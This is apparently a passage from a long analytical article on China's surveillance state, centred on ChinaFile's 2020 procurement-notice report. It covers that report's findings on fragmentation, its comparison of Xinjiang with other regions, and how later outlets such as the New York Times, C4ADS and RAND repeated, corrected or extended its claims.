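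Sharing has been much slower to arrive than the standard. The Ministry of Public Security had planned for police across the country to share video by 2015, but in a policy issued that year the central authorities complained that they did not. They also criticised "imperfect laws and regulations", and a national regulation on public video systems did not come into force until April 2025. In Shanghai, the Putuo District government refuses project funds to offices that have not connected all their existing public cameras to its shared platform, which suggests that some are unwilling to do so.

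Police in another Shanghai district, Changning, described their system in a July 2026 tender. Their own cameras already followed the GB/T 28181 standard, and the software could manage a million video feeds, but the system could not take in private cameras and had only a limited ability to share video with the district government's network. Hoffman was right about the standardisation, but it had not produced a single system, as Batke and Ohlberg said. Two offices that use the same standard can exchange video only once someone has connected them and decided who may watch.

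In ChinaFile's summary, Batke and Ohlberg argue that despite the gaps, the system "doesn't need to work perfectly" to control people. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in the main feature that people censor themselves when they believe the state is watching. Byler adds that rumours in Xinjiang make people think the technology is better than it is.

This mechanism depends on people noticing the surveillance, and outside Xinjiang many apparently don't notice it. ChinaFile reports that many citizens don't realise how closely the authorities can watch them, and that some offices asked for equipment they could operate discreetly. In a 2019 opt-in survey by a Beijing research centre, 57 percent of respondents worried that someone could track their whereabouts, but about two-thirds thought facial recognition had made places like stations and schools safer.

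Human labour may better explain how an imperfect system can still control people. In *Minxin Pei* (Cheung, 2024), an interview with the political scientist, Pei says that authoritarian rule in China relies less on facial recognition than on informers and state workers. If he is right, unlinked databases matter less than they seem to, because a local official who knows the residents can make up for some of the missing connections.

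### How far Xinjiang differs

The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* recounts that earlier reporting often treated Xinjiang as a testing ground for technology that the authorities then spread to the rest of China. Batke and Ohlberg place more weight on what Xinjiang and other regions already had in common. Planners in Shawan, in Xinjiang, cited the 2015 national policy to justify their cameras. Offices in Beijing and at least four provinces sought the same kind of platform for private video, and planners in Fujian, Jiangxi and Jiangsu also divided territory by geography. In their account, Xinjiang differs mainly in that police there watch all members of certain ethnic and religious groups, while police elsewhere concentrate on particular kinds of people.

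The plans for Xiqiao and Shawan allow a rough comparison.

| | Xiqiao, Guangdong | Shawan, Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 300,000 | A little over 200,000 |
| Planned cameras | At least 1,400 by 2019 | 4,791 in the 2017 plan |
| Residents per camera | About 210 | About 40 |
| Facial recognition cameras | 300 | 70 |
| Residents per facial recognition camera | About 1,000 | About 2,900 |

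Shawan planned five times as many cameras per resident, but Xiqiao planned more with facial recognition. The plans' dates probably explain part of that difference, since facial recognition spread quickly between 2017 and 2019. Still, the more advanced cameras were not reserved for Xinjiang. Most of Shawan's facial recognition cameras were meant for mosques, and Xiqiao's for places that everyone uses.

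Officials outside Xinjiang also sought technology to target people by ethnicity. In several notices, officials in Guangxi and Beijing asked for facial recognition that could tell whether a person was Uyghur. Officials in Gansu and Chongqing, and the railway police, wanted software to determine ethnicity, and officials in one Fujian county wanted to monitor places where Uyghurs lived. Such a system singles out a small minority in a province with few Uyghurs, whereas in Xinjiang it covers a large part of the population.

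ChinaFile acknowledges two major exceptions to the similarity between surveillance tools in Xinjiang and the rest of China: the checkpoints throughout Xinjiang, and the convenience police stations, which otherwise appear only in Tibet. Byler's follow-up suggests these exceptions matter more than the main feature allows. He counts more than 7,700 convenience police stations in Xinjiang, and thousands of checkpoints that scan faces and phones. The authorities had also collected biometric data from nearly every resident, which gave the face-recognition software better photographs to match against.

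Xinjiang's police hired 90,000 contract assistants at the start of 2017. One of them, a Kazakh man named Baimurat, later described plugging people's phones into a device that, according to Byler, searched for up to 53,000 signs of religious or political activity. A camera in Xinjiang may be identical to one in Guangdong, but it is part of a very different system, because police in Xinjiang can stop the person it films at the next corner, search their phone and send them to a camp.

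The thin evidence from Xinjiang also weakens the comparison. The dataset contains only 176 notices from the region, and the one county that the feature examines closely has a Han majority, unlike southern Xinjiang. If officials removed the most sensitive notices, the remaining ones would make Xinjiang's purchases look more like those elsewhere than they really were.

### Do the systems lead to arrests?

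Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that proving a digital system led to someone's capture is "like trying to find a needle in the sea". Byler's follow-up describes one fairly clear case. Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from the Hui Muslim minority, had spent months in detention in Kuytun, a city near Shawan. In the summer of 2019, after her release, she scanned her identity card and looked into a camera at a shopping mall checkpoint. An alarm sounded, and guards stopped her because she had left the area the police had restricted her to. The system worked, but she had scanned her card, which made identifying her much easier than finding a face in a crowd.

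In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times. The Golden Shield Project, a national police programme, first built population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. It then added street cameras in about 650 pilot counties and districts, in waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu counted political detentions in each county from 2006 to 2017, using a database that a US congressional commission compiles from the records of human rights groups.

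The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in pilot counties after the cameras arrived with the change elsewhere over the same years. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and their trends were nearly parallel before the last and largest wave. Pilot counties then detained about 0.095 more political prisoners a year than the others, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. Xu calls this almost a doubling. The increase amounts to one extra prisoner per county roughly every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilots. The effect remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, though its size varied with the statistical model.

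Xu also studied the earlier databases and tracking tools. Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4 to 12 percent more in places that finished installing them early, while welfare spending grew more slowly. Xu argues that a government able to identify its most determined opponents can arrest them instead of spending to keep everyone content. The spending figures are weaker evidence of repression than the detentions, because the same budgets pay for fighting ordinary crime.

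The study supports Batke and Ohlberg's claim that surveillance can be effective without being seamless, because most of the extra detentions came from camera systems built before the 2015 complaint about poor networking. It can't show that a camera identified any particular prisoner. It also doesn't cover the peak of facial recognition buying in 2018 and 2019, which the study of unrest by Beraja and colleagues does cover.

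By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Alternatively, the other counties may have caught up by buying their own cameras under Sharp Eyes.

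## How journalists, scholars and policymakers used the report

Journalists were the first to use the report. Some led their stories with the limits of Chinese surveillance and others with its growth.

### The first coverage

The China Project, a news site then called SupChina, wrote that China's surveillance state was "not yet a panopticon". The South China Morning Post made the same point in an article headlined "In China, is Big Brother everywhere? Not quite yet, report says".

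That "yet" implies the gaps will close. When the newspaper interviewed Ohlberg and Batke, only Ohlberg predicted that they would. She said the system was more fragmented than people think, but that with so much money going into it, "ultimately, it's a matter of time". She also expected equipment to become cheaper and coverage to spread. Batke thought full integration mattered less, and repeated the report's argument that an imperfect system can still serve the party-state. The notices support Ohlberg's point that local offices were paying to connect their systems, but they can't show how long the work will take.

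Batke also rejected a common description of Xinjiang, telling the newspaper that "[Xinjiang] is not a laboratory" because the authorities try things all over China and use many of the same technologies elsewhere. Procurement notices are good evidence that the same technologies are used elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the authorities try things all over China, since a notice records where an office sought a technology, not where anyone first tried it.

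*The world's largest surveillance system is growing* (McGregor 2020), published in Fortune, leads with the nearly 1,900 percent rise in notices, the least reliable of ChinaFile's national figures. It calls the notices "procurement orders", although many were only requests.

McGregor also reported a backlash within China. Hangzhou had just published a draft law that would stop property managers from using facial recognition in residential compounds without residents' permission. Guo Bing, a professor, was suing a wildlife park in the city that had tried to make him scan his face months after he bought an annual pass. The draft law and the lawsuit both concerned private operators, and neither would have stopped the police, the main buyers in ChinaFile's data, from installing more cameras.

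### The Tibet objection

Tenzin Norgay, a research analyst at the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, reviewed the report in the group's *Long march to perfecting the state of surveillance in China*. He praised Batke and Ohlberg for making 76,000 documents readable through three case studies. He wrote that their finding that police in Xinjiang target whole ethnic and religious groups matched what Tibetans had experienced for decades. He also called the three places representative because they are far apart. ChinaFile does not claim they are representative and chose them for the detail in their documents.

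One critic complained that the report mentions Tibet only once. He placed Tibet with Xinjiang at the extreme end of Chinese surveillance because it also has convenience police stations and checkpoints throughout its territory. To show that evidence was available, he searched the same procurement website for Tibet and listed seven notices, which covered DNA databases and laboratory supplies, drones for the Lhasa police, video networks and cloud computing for investigations.

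This is a fair criticism of the report's emphasis, since readers learn almost nothing about the region that most resembles Xinjiang. It is a weaker criticism of the dataset, because four of the seven notices date from after ChinaFile's May 2020 cut-off, and a search for surveillance of public spaces would probably have missed DNA kits anyway.

Norgay sometimes draws conclusions that a procurement notice can't support. He concludes from a single drone notice that the Lhasa police "will soon deploy" drones. He also gives the price of one DNA purchase as 1 billion yuan. That figure looks doubtful, because Tibet has fewer than 4 million people and the sum would equal 7 percent of the total ChinaFile found for Project Sharp Eyes nationwide.

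### What changed in the retelling

Several of ChinaFile's claims changed as other writers repeated them.

| Retelling | What ChinaFile reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| McGregor: Xiqiao installed more than 1,400 video cameras and over 300 facial recognition cameras | ChinaFile: officials aimed to install at least 1,400 cameras, including the 300 | A plan became an installation, and 300 cameras seem to count twice |
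| McGregor: Project Sharp Eyes began in 2018 | It began in 2015 | The campaign starts three years late |
| *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*: governments spent 2.1 billion dollars on surveillance cameras from 2016 to 2020 | The sum covers purchases whose notices mention Sharp Eyes | One campaign became all camera spending |
| The China Project: China has "the most agile, invasive, and omnipresent" surveillance capabilities in the world | "Perhaps the most agile" | The hedge disappeared |
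| South China Morning Post: notices rose almost 19-fold | They increased by nearly 1,900 percent | The 2019 count was nearly 20 times that of 2010 |

ChinaFile may itself be responsible for the missing "perhaps", since its own one-page summary drops the word too.

Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz's mistake understates national camera spending rather than exaggerating it, because they treat the Sharp Eyes total as all camera spending. They argue that data from state surveillance could help Chinese AI research, and they cite ChinaFile to support a statement that the number of cameras had grown almost exponentially. A single spending total for several years cannot show that growth, even if it is labeled correctly. ChinaFile's yearly counts of facial recognition awards would have been better evidence, though they count purchases, not cameras.

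The Xiqiao error matters more because Fortune's readers would have thought the cameras were already installed. The Hong Kong newspaper told its readers that the notices did not show whether officials got what they wanted.

### The New York Times series

The New York Times made the most ambitious use of ChinaFile's documents in June 2022, when it published a two-part series on Chinese surveillance and an accompanying video. ChinaFile supplied about 100,000 procurement documents for the research, which built on its 2020 report. Muyi Xiao, one of the reporters, had previously worked at ChinaFile.

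Xiao and her colleague Paul Mozur later discussed their methods at the Overseas Press Club of America. Bouchard writes in *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China's Expanding Surveillance State* that they had gathered material for two years. China had expelled Mozur in 2020, and he was working from Seoul. Xiao said reporting on the ground "would be more ideal". Mozur valued the documents because officials write frankly when explaining to contractors what they need.

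The reporters also obtained an internal product presentation from Megvii, a large surveillance contractor, and questioned companies and hotels. Xiao searched the Chinese internet for videos that governments had posted to advertise their work, including local news clips of officials collecting DNA.

#### Phones, faces and DNA

Qian and colleagues reported that all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions were using phone trackers. These included WiFi sniffers and IMSI catchers, which identify a phone by the number on its SIM card. The count is based largely on bidding documents, which are better evidence of demand than of use. In 2020, ChinaFile had named only some of the places that sought sniffers. Police in one Guangdong county hoped their trackers would detect a Uyghur-to-Chinese dictionary app, a sign that the phone's owner was probably Uyghur.

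Police in Fujian estimated in a bidding document that their system held 2.5 billion facial images at any given time. The province has a little over 40 million people, so that is about 60 images per resident. The total reflects how often cameras photograph the same people and is a poor measure of how many of them the software can identify.

The series went furthest beyond the 2020 report in its coverage of biological data. Police were collecting DNA from men with no connection to any crime. The Y chromosome passes from father to son with few changes, so one man's profile also helps identify his male relatives over several generations. Qian and colleagues traced the first large male DNA database to Henan province in 2014 and found that at least 25 of the 31 provinces and regions had built one by 2022. In Xinjiang, a contractor built an iris database in about 2017 that could hold records for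 30 million people, more than the region's population. Police in Zhongshan, Guangdong, wanted audio recorders on their cameras that could pick up voices from at least 300 feet away.

The series supports Batke and Ohlberg on fragmentation. In one document, the Ministry of Public Security listed the lack of centralised data among the biggest problems with the country's video surveillance. The manager in Fuzhou denied that the camera in a hotel lobby had facial recognition. Reporters could put questions like that to only a few of the people and businesses named in the 100,000 documents, so much else in them remained unchecked.

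#### Software that looks for future trouble

The second part, *'An Invisible Cage'* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), is about software meant to warn police of crimes and protests before they happen. It draws on hundreds of procurement documents, many of them from ChinaFile, along with patents, company presentations and police research papers. IPVM supplied the documents about Tianjin.

Police there had bought Hikvision software that scored petitioners on how likely they were to travel to Beijing to complain. Officers could record a person's temperament as "paranoid" or "short tempered". Low social status or a major tragedy raised the score, so a family seeking redress for a fatal accident would get a higher score because of the death.

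More than a hundred of the documents describe blacklists of key persons. In Zhouning, a rural county in Fujian, police bought 439 cameras in 2018 and listed the coordinates for each. Nine were to go outside the homes of people with mental illness. Some buyers wanted a "red list" of people the system must ignore, and in one document, from Guangdong, this list was for government officials.

Mozur and colleagues call the technologies "largely unproven", but they offer some evidence that police use them. State media described an automated alert that led police to a man in a pyramid scheme. Police in southern China reported refusing a woman permission to join her husband in Hong Kong after software flagged the marriage as suspicious. Both stories come from authorities with a reason to advertise successes, and neither includes the number of false alarms.

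The testimony of Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner, is more useful because it describes what surveillance did to someone it targeted, which procurement notices cannot show. Zhang had once reached Beijing just by avoiding the main highways. By 2022 he was turning off his phone, paying in cash and buying train tickets to false destinations. He said officers now came to his house whenever his phone went dead, though his account can't establish which system alerted them.

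The article opens with the claim that China's more than 1.4 billion people "are constantly watched". The claim goes beyond what ChinaFile concluded in 2020, and Zhang's trips to Beijing are evidence against the claim.

Other researchers encountered ChinaFile's documents through the newspaper. The executive summary of *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), a report on policing in Tibet by Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch, links to the second article. The two groups also forensically analyzed an app, which gave them evidence about surveillance in use that does not depend on what the authorities publish.

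### Online opinion

Batke and Ohlberg applied the same method to the internet in ChinaFile's *Message Control*, published in December 2020. It uses some 3,100 notices from January 2007 to August 2020 in which offices sought software or staff to monitor and influence what people say online. Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers in the contract awards, followed by the police, but courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices also bought such systems.

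In Beijing alone, about 40 Party and state offices had each sought their own monitoring of online opinion. As with cameras, there were few centralised systems for sharing the data, but the reasons were different. The central government wanted local camera networks to connect, whereas in 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, directed agencies at every level to set up their own monitoring of online opinion. Offices also mainly wanted to know what people were saying about them, so another agency's data would often have been useless. Christian Göbel, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, added that officials competing for promotion have little reason to help one another.

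This refines the 2020 argument about fragmentation. A separate system can be a sign of failure in one field, while in another it can show that officials were following instructions.

A Beijing court sought 10,000 accounts on the social network Weibo and 20,000 on other sites, so that its commenters could appear to be posting from 40 cities. The notices also show that offices freely copied requirements. A court in Tibet and an urban management office in Beijing, writing six months apart, asked for monitoring of the same minimum number of websites and forums.

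### C4ADS and the border regions

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, examined procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It includes 41,729 records from Tibet, the region that Norgay said ChinaFile had neglected. Its numbers look much larger than ChinaFile's, but the two sets measure different things.

| | ChinaFile, 2020 | C4ADS, September 2026 |
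|---|---|---|
| Headline number | 76,375 notices | 346,298 records |
| What it counts | Notices that matched the search | All records reviewed, before filtering |
| Rule for a match | A surveillance term and a security-related purchaser | At least two of 165 surveillance terms |
| Matches in Xinjiang | 176 notices, 2004 to 2020 | 368 contracts, 2020 to 2025 |

The headline number of 346,298 records comes from a Newsweek article, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Their regional figures add up to 900 more than their total, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. They also write that C4ADS found the records by searching for surveillance terms. But *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) quotes C4ADS's own description, which is that it used the terms to filter within the records. Most of the 346,298 records therefore have nothing to do with surveillance.

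C4ADS counted buyers of every kind, so its 368 contracts in Xinjiang don't necessarily show that it recovered what ChinaFile had missed. Public Security Bureaus were the listed buyer in only 55 of them, or 15 percent. Kondi concludes that police are the primary buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions, in line with ChinaFile. But ChinaFile's figure of 65 percent came from a search limited to security-related offices, and the Xinjiang contracts suggest that a broader search would have found a much smaller police share.

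Like ChinaFile, C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites. It treats comparisons between regions as "indicative rather than definitive".

#### The laboratory dispute

Kondi's earlier report, *Hardwired Repression* (2026), calls Xinjiang a "laboratory for digital authoritarianism", the description that Batke had rejected. C4ADS searched about 420,000 projects there for mentions of data centres. Evidence from a single region can show how intensive its surveillance is, but showing that technology began there and then spread would require dates from other regions, which Kondi's project records do not include. She does cite researchers who found that measures moved back and forth between Xinjiang and Tibet, which better supports the idea of a testing ground, though only for those two regions.

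One of her cases is a vocational school in Yanqi county that signed a contract for a 796,900-renminbi "smart campus" in October 2024. The plan included 15 facial recognition devices, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances, that would send alerts when students broke a curfew. ChinaFile's search would have missed this purchase because a school is not a security office. Kondi writes that American technology "tracks" the students, but her evidence is a contract and its specifications, some of which list American graphics cards only as options.

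#### From contracts to sanctions

Both C4ADS reports use contracts to support proposals to governments. Kondi argues that sanctions on named manufacturers do not reach the domestic distributors that police rely on. In Xinjiang, the suppliers with the most flagged contracts were a local technology company, with 14, and the regional branch of China Mobile, with ten. She therefore recommends measures aimed at distributors and end users.

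*Hardwired Repression* proposes that the US Commerce Department add China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. It also calls for checks on where sensitive equipment ends up after shipment, which would provide some of the evidence that procurement records lack.

### AI and the divided bureaucracy

By 2026, researchers were asking whether AI could overcome the divisions that ChinaFile had described. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* summarises a Financial Times analysis that found local governments across China deploying new AI systems to track people and predict unrest. The newspaper used just over a dozen procurement documents, but it also interviewed people familiar with the contracts, who could describe what happened after they were awarded.

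*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study by Mei and Jake Rinaldi published on 30 November 2026, argues that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. It describes the leadership's use of AI as "a workaround, not a restructuring", with platforms meant to give the central government a better view of what is happening at lower levels. This supports what Batke and Ohlberg wrote about fragmentation six years earlier. It also complicates Ohlberg's prediction that integration was a matter of time, because Beijing may gain a view across local systems while the offices that run them remain divided.
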